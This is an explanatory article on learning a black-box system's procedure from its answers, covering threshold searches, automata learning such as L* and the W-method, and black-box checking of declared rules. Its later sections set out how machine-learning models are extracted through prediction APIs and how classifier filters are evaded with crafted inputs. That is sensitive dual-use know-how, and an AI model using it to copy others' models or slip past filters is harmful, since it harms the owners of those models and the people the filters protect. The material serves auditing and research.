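# Inferring a black-box system's algorithm from its behaviour, and checking that it runs the algorithm it declares

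## What can be learned about a system from its inputs and outputs?

A black box is a system with visible inputs and outputs but hidden inner workings. The term grew out of radar and electronics work during the Second World War, and W. Ross Ashby gave an early general account of the idea in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined an experimenter with a sealed device of unknown origin, who flips its switches, writes down what the dials do, and gradually builds a working model of the device from that record alone.

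Many of the black boxes people now deal with are software, such as credit scoring, search ranking, pricing, and AI services that customers reach only over the internet. The operator often describes how the system decides. The procedure described is the declared algorithm, and the system that actually answers users is the deployed system. An outsider can send the deployed system inputs, called queries, and read its answers. The outsider may hope to learn from these queries and answers what procedure the system runs, and whether it is the declared one.

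### Function, algorithm and implementation

Sorting is a function that pairs every possible list with its sorted version. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, any sorting program should return 1, 2, 5, 8, but programs can use different algorithms to get there. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half (giving 2, 5 and 1, 8), then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Quicksort picks one number, say the 5, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, then sorts each side the same way. Both algorithms return identical lists. An implementation is particular code running on a particular machine. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) separates the levels in much this way, using the example of a professor who asks a class to program one algorithm and gets a different program from each student who doesn't copy.

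Queries sample the function a system computes. Any conclusion about its algorithm or implementation is an inference that needs extra support, and some details cannot be learned from queries at all. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A neural network computes its outputs using learned numbers called weights. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights going into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights coming out by the same constant leaves every output unchanged, so nobody can recover the exact weights from outputs alone, however many they collect.

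The line between one algorithm and another is also less sharp than the sorting example suggests. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use either division or repeated subtraction. For 1,000 and 3, the division version needs two divisions and the subtraction version needs 335 subtractions, and both return 1. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that people can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm, and that no precise definition will settle all such cases. The operator therefore has to fix the level of detail in its declaration, since "we use Euclid's method" covers both versions and "we use repeated division" covers only one.

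Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. Trying every input is usually infeasible, so investigators instead measure an agreement rate, the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the two systems give the same output. An agreement rate is nearly meaningless without its distribution, because the rate can differ greatly from one distribution to another. Jagielski and colleagues trained models to imitate a classifier of small pictures of clothing, using the classifier's answers as training data. The models agreed with the classifier on about 93% of ordinary test pictures, but on only 59% to 66% of pictures made of random pixels, depending on the training set-up.

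### Passive data and chosen queries

Sometimes an investigator has only records of other people's use of the system. The Tow Center's *Reverse Engineering*, a guide for journalists, describes teacher rankings that reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information request while the inputs to the ranking formula stayed hidden. According to the guide, having only the outputs is the most common situation in data journalism. In other cases, reporters can see some of the inputs but can't control them. Investigators are in the best position when they can choose the inputs themselves. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, calls this black-box access, in which the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs.

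Choosing the inputs can separate causes that usually occur together. If a lender's poorer applicants also tend to carry heavier debts, it is hard to tell from past refusals which of the two caused them, but a tester can submit a made-up applicant with a low income and no debt. Choosing inputs also reduces the number of queries needed, because each query can depend on the answers so far. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, describes this loop as the defining feature of the interactive approach. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a method for locating a single threshold that needs only log₂(m) + 1 chosen examples to match a passive learner given m labelled ones, so 11 chosen examples can replace 1,024.

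How much each query reveals depends on what the system returns. Jagielski and colleagues list the possible outputs of a classifier from least to most informative: the winning label alone, the label with a confidence score, the scores of the top few labels, the scores of all labels, and the raw numbers from which the system computes those scores. Other systems return a ranking or text. A bare "refused" carries at most one bit of information, while "Refused, income 4,000 too low" would reveal the income threshold in a single query.

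Response time is also an output, even if the operator didn't intend it to be. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as the one by Blass and colleagues, contrasts two ways to find the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network, an efficient method and a brute-force search through all the candidates. Both give the same answer, but on all but small networks the brute-force search would take measurably longer.

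### A lender with two conditions

Suppose a lender declares the rule "approve if income is at least 30,000 and debt is at most 40% of income". An investigator who has not seen the numbers tries to find them from replies of only "approved" or "refused". The investigator assumes the rule has the form "approve if income is at least T and debt is at most r% of income", where T is a multiple of 1,000 from 1,000 to 128,000.

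Every applicant in the first round has no debt, so that the debt condition doesn't affect the results. Each query then tests the middle of the range that is still possible.

| Query | Income submitted | Answer | Values of T still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | approved | 1,000 to 64,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | approved | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| 3 | 16,000 | refused | 17,000 to 32,000 |
| 4 | 24,000 | refused | 25,000 to 32,000 |
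| 5 | 28,000 | refused | 29,000 to 32,000 |
| 6 | 30,000 | approved | 29,000 to 30,000 |
| 7 | 29,000 | refused | 30,000 |

To find the debt limit, r% of income, the investigator holds income at 100,000, safely above the threshold, and varies the debt. Debts can exceed a year's income, so r could be any whole number from 0 to 127. The investigator tries debts of 64%, 32%, 48%, 40%, 44%, 42% and 41% of income, in that order. The system approves 32% and 40% and refuses the rest, so r = 40. This brings the total to fourteen queries.

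No method can guarantee to find T and r in fewer than 14 queries, because there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 = 2¹⁴ possible pairs and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number remaining. By the same logic, finding the income threshold to the nearest unit of currency, which is a thousand times finer, takes only about ten more queries. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) states the general result that the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and that no method can beat this rate for most hypothesis classes of interest.

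The hypothesis class is the set of procedures that the investigator is willing to consider, here all rules with one income threshold and one debt percentage. The fourteen answers picked out one rule from that set, but they gave no evidence that the lender's actual rule is in it. If the lender also refused everyone from certain postcodes, but all fourteen made-up applicants lived at one acceptable address, every answer would have been the same and the investigator would have announced the same two-part rule with the same confidence.

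Test answers can fail to reveal a wrong guess about a condition's form as easily as a missing condition. If the lender had capped debt at a flat 40,000 regardless of income, the fourteen answers would again have been the same, because 40% of 100,000 is 40,000. One more applicant, with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 30,000, would distinguish the two rules. The lender would refuse this applicant under the percentage rule and approve them under the flat cap. But a tester would need to think of the flat cap to see why that applicant is worth testing.

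An auditor can also work without a hypothesis class. Cen and Alur point out that if a system always gives the same answer to the same input, submitting every possible input recovers its behaviour exactly. For the lender, with incomes and debts in the coarse steps used above and 1,000 postcode areas, this would take about 16 million applications. Assuming a hypothesis class reduces the number to fourteen, but the assumption is only as good as the reasons for making it, and those mostly come from outside the queries. For example, an application form that asks for a postcode is a fair hint that postcode belongs in the hypothesis class. The Tow Center guide urges reporters to interview a system's designers and read the documents as well as vary the inputs.

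### A model in place of the rule

Suppose the lender now replaces the rule with a model trained on its past decisions but leaves the declaration unchanged. A model trained to imitate the declared algorithm and run in its place is a learned substitute. This one imitates the rule well, but its thresholds are slightly different. It approves debt-free applicants with incomes of 29,400 or more and, at an income of 100,000, allows debts of up to 40.4%. The fourteen queries return the same results as before, so the investigator reconstructs "30,000 and 40%", which matches the declaration exactly, and wrongly concludes that the lender is running the declared rule.

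If the rule and the model differ on one in 200 ordinary applicants, they agree on 99.5% of them, but on none of the debt-free applicants earning between 29,400 and 29,999.

Small errors near the thresholds are a relatively mild failure. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, trained neural networks on decisions generated from known rules and checked which conditions the networks had learned. One rule, for a fictional welfare benefit, had only two conditions: a pension age that differed by sex, and a distance to hospital that had opposite effects for in-patients and out-patients. The networks learned this rule with around 99% accuracy, and their decisions changed at the right values, much like those of the lender's substitute.

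The full version of the benefit had six conditions. After training on 2,400 cases, the networks scored about 99% on ordinary test cases. Steging and colleagues then built cases in which every condition held except possibly one, so that this one alone decided the outcome. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 53% on the cases that isolated age and to 50% on those that isolated distance, about what guessing would achieve. The ordinary test had missed this failure because the average ineligible person in it failed about four conditions, so a classifier that used only four of the six would have got 98.95% of the cases right. With 50,000 training cases, the ordinary score rose to 99.8%, but the isolating scores rose only to between 60% and 67%. Changing the training data so that each ineligible person failed exactly one condition helped more, adding roughly 30 percentage points to the isolating scores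 of the networks trained on 2,400 cases.

A learned substitute may agree with the system on most everyday inputs and still be off by a few hundred in income, or lack a condition entirely. Past decisions at a real lender probably look more like the ordinary cases in this experiment than the specially built ones, since refused applicants often fail several conditions.

### Reconstruction, departure and confirmation

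The lender's case contains three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is reconstructing a procedure, which means producing a surrogate, the investigator's own version of the hidden rule. This requires no declared algorithm, and it succeeds by degree, according to how often a surrogate from a given hypothesis class matches the system's outputs on a given distribution of inputs.

Finding a departure from a declared procedure can take far fewer queries. One debt-free applicant with an income of 29,600 is enough, because the declared rule refuses this applicant and the deployed system approves them. If the system repeats its answer, the only remaining question is whether the declaration allowed exceptions. The investigator needs to know the correct answer under the declaration, but not what the system is running instead. They can work out that answer by hand for two conditions, or use a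 reference implementation (a trusted copy of the declared algorithm) for anything longer. The most useful queries also differ. The halving search made most of its queries far from 30,000, whereas someone who already knows the declared number would start with 29,999 and 30,000.

Confirming that there is no departure means ruling one out on every input, including those nobody sent. Matching answers can only be evidence that a departure is rare or unlikely, and the number needed depends on how rare a departure one is prepared to miss. Full access doesn't solve the problem in general. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with access to all the weights, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yanofsky notes that for programs in general, no procedure can decide equivalence in every case. A rule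 with two thresholds is much simpler than these general cases, but the lender's substitute is not such a rule.

In practice, an audit's result depends a good deal on what the auditor presumes at the start. Cen and Alur frame audits as statistical tests and show that the auditor can presume either compliance or non-compliance. After the fourteen matching answers, an auditor who presumes that the lender follows its rule will report compliance, because no answer has contradicted that presumption, while one who presumes the opposite will ask the lender for more evidence.

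## How is a system with internal states reconstructed from its responses?

The lender in the earlier example judges each application separately, so the same applicant always gets the same answer. In many other systems, earlier inputs affect later answers. A login page that locks after three wrong passwords will accept the right password after two mistakes but refuse it after three. An investigator who records only each password and its answer can't explain why the same password sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The investigator needs to reconstruct the system's internal states and what each input does in each state.

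The standard model for a system with internal states is a Mealy machine. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) defines it as a set of states, one of them the starting state, with an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. The login has two inputs (a right or wrong password), two outputs (accepted or refused) and four states. In this version, each successful login ends at once and clears the count of mistakes.

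| State | Right password | Wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | accepted, no mistakes | refused, one mistake |
| One mistake | accepted, no mistakes | refused, two mistakes |
| Two mistakes | accepted, no mistakes | refused, locked |
| Locked | refused, locked | refused, locked |

The investigator sees only "accepted" or "refused". With a single attempt, the investigator can't tell the top three states apart, because the system accepts the right password and refuses a wrong one in all three.

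### Moore's negative result

Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that, whatever finite experiment someone performs on a machine, some other machine would have given the same answers.

Such a machine is easy to construct for the login. Suppose the investigator restarts the login many times and never makes more than 500 attempts between restarts. A second login could behave identically for 500 attempts and then let anyone in from the 501st. It needs more states because it has to count the attempts, but it still has finitely many, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the original. A longer series of attempts would rule out this login, but not one that counts further before letting anyone in. Frohme cites Moore for the general consequence that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary black box is equivalent to a given model.

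A limit on the number of states removes the difficulty. If two machines have at most n states each and differ, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will produce different answers. We can show this by grouping the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, by their responses to every single input, then to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Each step either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step will split a group. If the machines differ, the first grouping has at least two groups, and there can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting must finish by length 2n − 1.

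An investigator who knows that the login has at most four states could therefore try all 128 possible sequences of seven attempts and identify its behaviour exactly. This limit rules out the login that opens on the 501st attempt, which has far more states. But the limit has to come from somewhere other than the answers, as the lender's hypothesis class did. Trying every sequence also quickly becomes impractical, since a limit of twenty states would require 2³⁹ sequences, or about 550 billion.

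### Angluin's L* algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, developed a much more efficient method called L*. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, explain that its running time is polynomial, whereas the number of sequences in the exhaustive approach grows exponentially with the number of states. Angluin's version learned machines that only accept or reject a sequence. Later researchers adapted it to Mealy machines, and the example below uses their version.

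The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner submits a sequence of inputs and gets back the system's response. The name comes from Angluin's setting, where the question was whether a sequence belonged to a set. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete model, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the system give different answers.

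The learner keeps the responses in an observation table. Each row is labelled with an input sequence that takes the system from its starting state to some state, and each column with a sequence to try from there. Each cell holds the last answer the system gives. If two rows have the same entries, the learner provisionally treats their sequences as leading to the same state.

Before turning the table into a model, the learner checks that it is closed and consistent. The table is closed if adding one more input to any row that stands for a state gives a row with the same entries as an existing state's row. If the new row matches none of them, the learner has found a new state and adds it. The table is consistent if any two rows with the same entries still match after the same input is added to both. If they don't, the rows stand for different states, and the learner adds a column that separates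 them.

For the login, let R be a right password and X a wrong one.

1. The learner starts with an empty sequence and tries R and X. The login accepts R and refuses X. The learner then finds the same pattern after one R and after one X. All three rows match, so the table is closed and consistent, and it gives a model with a single state in which the right password always works. This has taken six membership queries.
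2. The learner submits the one-state model as an equivalence query. The teacher returns the counterexample XXXR, because the model would accept the last password and the login refuses it.
3. The learner adds XXXR and its beginnings, X, XX and XXX, as rows. The login accepts R after X and after XX but refuses it after XXX. The rows X and XX therefore match, but adding another X to each gives XX and XXX, which don't match. The table is inconsistent, and the learner adds the column XR to separate X from XX.
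4. The empty row and the row X still match. Adding an X to each gives X and XX, which the new column has just separated, so the table is inconsistent again. The learner adds the column XXR.

The main part of the table now looks like this. It leaves out the column for a single X, since the login rejects every wrong password.

| Inputs so far | then R | then XR | then XXR | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
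| none | accepted | accepted | accepted | no mistakes |
| X | accepted | accepted | refused | one mistake |
| XX | accepted | refused | refused | two mistakes |
| XXX | refused | refused | refused | locked |
| XXXR | refused | refused | refused | locked |

The rows show four different patterns, so the model has four states. Adding one more input to any row leads to one of these patterns (XXR, for instance, leads back to "no mistakes"), so the table is closed. It is also consistent, and the model built from it matches the real login, which the teacher confirms at the second equivalence query. The run uses 34 different membership queries. In general, each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, so learning a machine with n states never takes more than n equivalence queries.

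L* depends on choosing its own queries. The one-state model would perfectly fit a log in which nobody typed three wrong passwords in a row. Finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed set of records is also NP-hard.

Every membership query also has to start in the same state. For a real login, that could mean using 34 test accounts or having an administrator unlock one account repeatedly. Frohme notes that a reset may mean restarting a whole hardware simulator, and therefore designed a learning algorithm that aims to use fewer resets, even if some queries get longer.

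### Replacing the teacher with tests

In the example, the teacher supplied XXXR. A real black box can answer membership queries, since anyone can type in passwords and see what happens, but it can't answer an equivalence query. Frohme says the usual substitute is to send many more membership queries and look for one whose response the model predicts wrongly. These queries can be random or follow a systematic plan called a conformance test.

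Random tests work well when a difference is easy to reach. Among random sequences of four attempts, one in sixteen will be XXXR. If the login locked after ten mistakes, only one in 2,048 random sequences of eleven attempts would reveal the lock. A later section covers the statistical question of how much confidence a given number of random tests justifies.

The best-known systematic plan is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed in the 1970s. It takes a model with n states and allows for the possibility that the real system has up to k more. Each test has four parts:

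- a sequence that should bring the system to a particular state of the model
- one further input, to test a transition out of that state
- any sequence of up to k inputs, to reach states that the model may lack
- a short sequence that helps to identify the state the system is now in, such as R, XR or XXR for the login.

If any answer differs from the model's prediction, the tester has found a counterexample and the learner can continue. If every answer matches, either the model is right or the system has more than n + k states. Ali and colleagues likewise explain that a finite set of tests can be complete only with a bound on the number of states.

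A system with n states and |Σ| possible inputs has n·|Σ| transitions. Each transition is tested with roughly |Σ|ᵏ middle sequences, and each of those with up to about n final sequences, so the total is roughly n²·|Σ|^(k+1) test sequences. For the login, with four states and two inputs, that is 32 sequences at k = 0 and 32,768 at k = 10.

The k = 10 tests would still miss some fairly simple departures. Suppose a locked account opens again when someone enters the right password thirteen times in a row. In the test sequences built from R, XR and XXR, the longest run of right passwords on a locked account is twelve: one to test the transition, ten in the middle and one at the end. The investigator would see about 33,000 matching results and keep a model in which locked accounts stay locked. This doesn't violate the W-method's guarantee, which covers up to ten extra states here, because the login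 has twelve. But whoever chose k = 10 could not have learned that from the matching results.

The number of test sequences needed grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, worked with systems that had up to 200 inputs, and could run this family of methods only for k up to 2. By the formula above, even a ten-state model with 200 inputs would need about 800 million sequences at k = 2, and each increase of 1 in k would multiply this by 200. Their final experiments used partly random tests instead of these methods.

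They also draw on a result by Vaandrager and Melse, which shows that these methods are guaranteed to find a fault if every state of the real system lies within k arbitrary inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. A system can have many extra states and still meet this condition, as long as they are all close to known ones. A state that can only be reached through an operator's secret sequence of fifteen inputs would usually be too far from the known states for the guarantee to apply.

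### Protocols, caches and legacy software

A real server may accept messages containing keys, version numbers and random values, with an enormous number of combinations. Investigators therefore put an adapter between the learner and the system. The learner chooses an abstract input, such as "send a login request", and the adapter turns it into an actual message. The adapter then translates the system's reply into one of a small number of abstract outputs.

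The adapter makes learning practical, but it also limits what the learner can find. If it always fills in the same username, the learned model can't show that another username gets special treatment. Leaving "wait" out of the inputs can similarly hide the effects of time. If a locked account opens again after half an hour, a quick experiment without that input will produce a model in which the account stays locked forever. A slower experiment might get two different answers to the same input sequence, which a deterministic Mealy machine can't represent.

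Learning has been productive for studying network protocols because their specifications state which messages may follow which. In 2015, De Ruiter and Poll applied the technique to implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Pellen and colleagues cite that work among several studies that used learning to look for bugs and security vulnerabilities in major protocols. They also summarise a study by Fiterau-Brostean and colleagues of three implementations of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. That study learned a model of each server and tested it against 12 requirements from the official description of SSH, using a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a stated rule. Each server violated at least one functional requirement. Pferscher and colleagues examined five Bluetooth Low Energy devices and found several crashes, some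 anomalies and a security vulnerability.

A partly wrong model can still be useful for this kind of work. When an investigator finds a possible violation in the model, they send the sequence that triggers it to the real server and check whether the violation occurs. If it does, the finding is valid even if the model is wrong about something else.

Vila and colleagues applied automata learning to processor caches in 2020. A cache is a small, fast memory, and when it fills up, the processor needs a policy for choosing which data to discard. The output is a response time, since reading cached data is faster than fetching it from main memory. An investigator can work out the policy by loading a series of data blocks and measuring which ones are still quick to read.

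Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager (2016) used learning to compare an old software component with its replacement. The old component served as the reference, so nobody needed a written specification of everything it did. They learned a model of each component and then compared the two models, which a computer can do exactly, unlike comparing two black boxes. Any difference between the models comes with a sequence of inputs that the engineers can try on both components. But if the models are the same, the components are equivalent only to the extent that both models are correct. An adapter that leaves out an input, or a test that stops too early, may leave the behaviour that differs out of both models.

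### Checking a rule before the model is complete

An investigator who already has a declared rule may not need to reconstruct the whole system. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which tests each provisional model against a specification instead of waiting for the final one. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) describes the procedure. The learner builds a model, and a model checker looks for a sequence on which the model breaks the rule. The investigator tries any such sequence on the real system. If the system also breaks the rule, the investigator has found a violation and can stop. If it doesn't, the model was wrong, and the learner uses the sequence as a counterexample to correct it. The investigator has to start the demanding search for other differences between the model and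 the system only when the model satisfies the rule.

Suppose the operator of the login declares that nobody can get in after three wrong passwords in a row. The first model has one state and accepts every right password, so the model checker immediately finds that XXXR breaks this rule in the model. The real login refuses the last password, so the learner has a counterexample to its model without needing a teacher. If the operator had forgotten to turn on the lock, the real login would have accepted that password, and the investigator would have found the violation on the seventh query.

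Pellen and colleagues systematically evaluated the idea on 77 models. Thirty described industrial controllers from the company ASML, and the rest described implementations of Bluetooth Low Energy, SSH and DTLS, a relative of TLS. The models contained 310 known violations of stated rules. The researchers simulated the models rather than using the original devices, because they estimated that running everything on real implementations would have taken decades. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

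Black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations in at least some runs, and an average of 278 per run. The comparison with ordinary learning, which checks only the finished model, covers 118 violations in the 32 models that ordinary learning could learn completely. Finding a violation took an average of 4,047 queries with black-box checking and 251,733 with ordinary learning. When the two methods are compared on each violation separately, black-box checking needed an average of 3% as many queries, and at most 53%.

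One controller had 3,966 states, but provisional models averaging 14 states were enough to show that it violated five of the 17 rules tested. Across the case studies, the provisional models averaged 17 states when they exposed a violation, compared with 210 for the full systems.

The learned models contributed a good deal to this result. Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with a conventional tester that was given the rules but didn't build a model of the system. They allowed the conventional tester ten times as many test cases as black-box checking had needed queries. On 48 relatively accessible violations, black-box checking found every one in every run, while the conventional tester found 32, only 17 of them in every run. For those 32, the conventional tester used an average of 127,137 individual inputs, and black-box checking used 1,212.

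Black-box checking saves almost no queries when there is no violation to find. For 43 fully learned systems that satisfied at least one of their rules, it took an average of 120,833 queries to finish, compared with 121,945 for ordinary learning. On some systems it needed up to 17% more queries than ordinary learning. An investigator can therefore often find a violation with a rough model, but has to learn nearly everything the ordinary method would learn before reporting that a system follows its rules.

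Even these figures leave out part of the work of confirming a model. Pellen and colleagues had the true models, so they could stop an experiment as soon as the learned model became correct. Someone investigating a real black box can't tell when that happens, so the final round of testing has no definite stopping point. An earlier team took two days to learn a model of a real SSH implementation, and spent about half of that time testing the final model.

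The benchmark may also not represent real systems well. Earlier researchers learned its protocol models from black boxes, so any behaviour they missed is absent from the benchmark too. The rules for the ASML controllers came from an automatic method that extracts properties from a model, and people might write different ones. I expect hidden states to be rarer in the benchmark than in real systems, though the evaluation doesn't measure that.

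Shijubo and colleagues tried to reduce final testing by temporarily making the rule stricter. If the declared rule requires "A or B" and the current model satisfies it, the model checker can test whether the model also satisfies "A and B". If it doesn't, the checker produces a sequence to try on the real system, and this sequence may reveal an error in the model with one query. A system that breaks only the stricter rule hasn't violated its declaration, so the procedure doesn't count that as a bug. On a simulated automatic transmission, the approach was up to 66% faster than standard black-box checking.

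An investigator with the source code can replace the final tests with a proof. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, learn a model from recorded runs, then use a model checker to search the code for steps that the model doesn't allow. They add each missing step to the learner's data as part of a new run. When no missing steps remain, they have a proof that the model covers every behaviour of the system, as seen through the chosen variables. This doesn't prove full equivalence, because the model may also allow behaviour that the system never shows.

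## How are formulas, decision trees, neural networks and programs recovered from their answers?

Automata learning suits systems that take a small set of inputs and remember earlier ones. Scoring formulas, decision trees and most neural networks treat each query separately, as the lender does, but their inputs are often numbers with too many possible values to try them all. An investigator can still recover many of these systems, sometimes exactly, by assuming a particular form for the calculation. This leaves a limited list of unknown numbers, and each answer narrows them down. The number of queries needed depends mostly on the form and on how much each answer reveals.

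### Linear and logistic scores

A linear score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions, converts such a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose a lender applies logistic regression to an applicant's income and debt and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The model's score is w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b, so the investigator has to find three numbers, w₁, w₂ and b. Each returned probability p converts back into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives one equation in those unknowns.

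| Income | Debt | Probability returned | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.4502 | −0.2 | w₁ + b = −0.2 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.0998 | −2.2 | w₂ + b = −2.2 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −1.2. With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the investigator can send them all at once.

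Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this method on logistic regression models for various public data sets. It needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹. The amount of training data behind a model does not affect the number of queries.

Three such equations in three unknowns have a solution even if the lender doesn't use logistic regression, so the investigator needs at least one more query to test that assumption. For an applicant with an income of 20,000 and a debt of 10,000, the recovered weights predict a score of −0.6 and a probability of 0.3543. If the lender returns 0.41, the assumed form is wrong.

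The assumed form can be wrong if the system transforms its inputs before computing the score. Amazon's prediction service, by default, sorted numerical inputs into bands and gave each band its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by searching for the values at which the output jumped, then solved for the weights. On one model this took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts.

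Rounding the probabilities offers little protection. If the lender in the example rounded to two decimal places, the investigator would still get weights of 0.79 and −1.20. In experiments on models with several possible labels, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their success. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

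### When only a yes or no comes back

Now suppose the lender hides the probability and returns "approved" whenever it is above 50%, that is, when the score is above zero. A formula with weights of 8 and −12 and a constant of −10 would make the same decisions as the original, so no number of queries can reveal the scale of the weights.

The investigator can still find the boundary between the two answers. A binary search on applicants with no debt shows that approvals start just above an income of 12,500. Another search, with income held at 50,000, shows that approvals stop at a debt of 25,000. Two points fix a straight line, so the rule must be "approve if income is above 12,500 plus 1.5 times the debt". This rule predicts all of the lender's decisions, but it doesn't show whether an approved applicant has a 51% or a 99% chance of repaying.

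*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave a general method of this kind for linear classifiers. It starts with one accepted and one rejected example and changes the inputs of one to match the other, one input at a time. The answer must flip at some point, and the input that flipped it has a non-zero weight. Starting from an example close to the boundary, the method then measures how far each other input has to move to change the answer, which gives the other weights relative to the first. Greater precision adds few queries, as in the earlier halving searches.

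Extraction takes more queries when the system hides its scores. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to run Lowd and Meek's method effectively on their logistic models, roughly 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. They also trained a copy on the system's answers, choosing each new batch of queries where the current copy's predictions were least certain. With this method, they needed 827 queries on average to get a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of the inputs tested.

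The search along each input requires values that can change gradually. If a spam filter records only whether each word is present, even finding out whether a word matters can be extremely hard. For example, a filter might block a message when the total weight of its words exceeds 10. Three words have weights of 4, 6 and 9, and a fourth has a weight of 0.5. The fourth word affects the decision only if the message contains the first two words but not the third, because only that combination adds up to exactly 10. With 40 other words, there would be about a trillion combinations. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a word matters is NP-complete in general.

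They also showed that a spammer doesn't need to solve it. If every changed word counts equally, an efficient method can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, even though much of the filter remains unknown.

### Decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, and the results lead to one of several endpoints, called leaves, each with its own answer. A tree has no weights to solve for, so the investigator needs to find out which features of the input it tests and where it splits them.

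Tramèr and colleagues noticed that prediction services usually returned a confidence score with each label, and that this score often differed from leaf to leaf. It could therefore serve as a name for the leaf that a query had reached. Suppose a lender's tree has these four leaves:

- income below 30,000: refused, confidence 0.91
- income of at least 30,000 and debt below 20,000: approved, confidence 0.88
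- income of at least 30,000, debt of at least 20,000, homeowner: approved, confidence 0.64
- income of at least 30,000, debt of at least 20,000, not a homeowner: refused, confidence 0.71.

The investigator starts with a homeowner with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 30,000, and the lender returns "approved, 0.64". Lowering only the debt changes the confidence to 0.88 once the debt falls below 20,000. Lowering only the income changes the answer to "refused, 0.91" once the income falls below 30,000, and changing only home ownership gives "refused, 0.71". The investigator now knows all three conditions for the first leaf and can repeat the search from an applicant in each of the other leaves.

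If the lender returned only labels, lowering the homeowner's debt would not change the answer, because both leaves approve. The investigator would discover the debt split only by testing an applicant who doesn't own a home. Two leaves with the same label and confidence can hide a split in the same way. One tree that Tramèr and colleagues studied had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. Their basic search reached only some of the leaves, and the copy agreed with the original on 92% of test cases.

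BigML, the service that hosted the trees, had a feature that solved this problem. It accepted queries with some inputs left blank and returned the answer stored at the point where the tree needed a missing value. A blank query therefore gave the answer stored at the first test. Filling in one input at a time showed which input this test used, and the search could then continue down the tree. With blank inputs, the copy of the 193-leaf tree matched the original on every case after 4,013 queries. For a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves, blank inputs cut the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150, and both searches recovered the tree's paths exactly.

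### Neural networks and changes of slope

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In the type that extraction researchers have studied most, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. As one of the network's inputs changes steadily, the graph of the network's output is made of straight segments, and its slope changes only where the sum inside some unit crosses zero.

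For example, suppose a network with two inputs and one such unit outputs 2 × max(0, 3x + y − 6). With y at 0, the output stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit of x. Increasing y from that same point raises the output by 2 for each unit of y, so the unit's weights must be in the ratio 3 to 1. If the weights are taken as 3 and 1, the constant must be −6, since the sum is zero at x = 2 and y = 0. The investigator can't tell whether the true weights are 3 and 1 or 6 and 2, because the outputs can be identical either way, as the earlier rescaling example showed.

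The sign of the weights does matter. A unit that switches on as x increases bends the output by the same amount as one that switches off, and in a larger network the effects of the other units obscure which side is flat. To determine the sign, the investigator looks for small changes to the input that move only this unit's sum up or down. The output stays the same in the direction that leaves the unit off.

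Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended this idea to networks with several layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They searched along random lines through the input space for points where the output's slope changed, and calculated a set of weights at each one. Weights calculated from the same first-layer unit agreed up to scale. Those from units in deeper layers looked random, so the researchers discarded them. Once they knew the first layer, they could calculate its output and treat the second layer as the new first layer.

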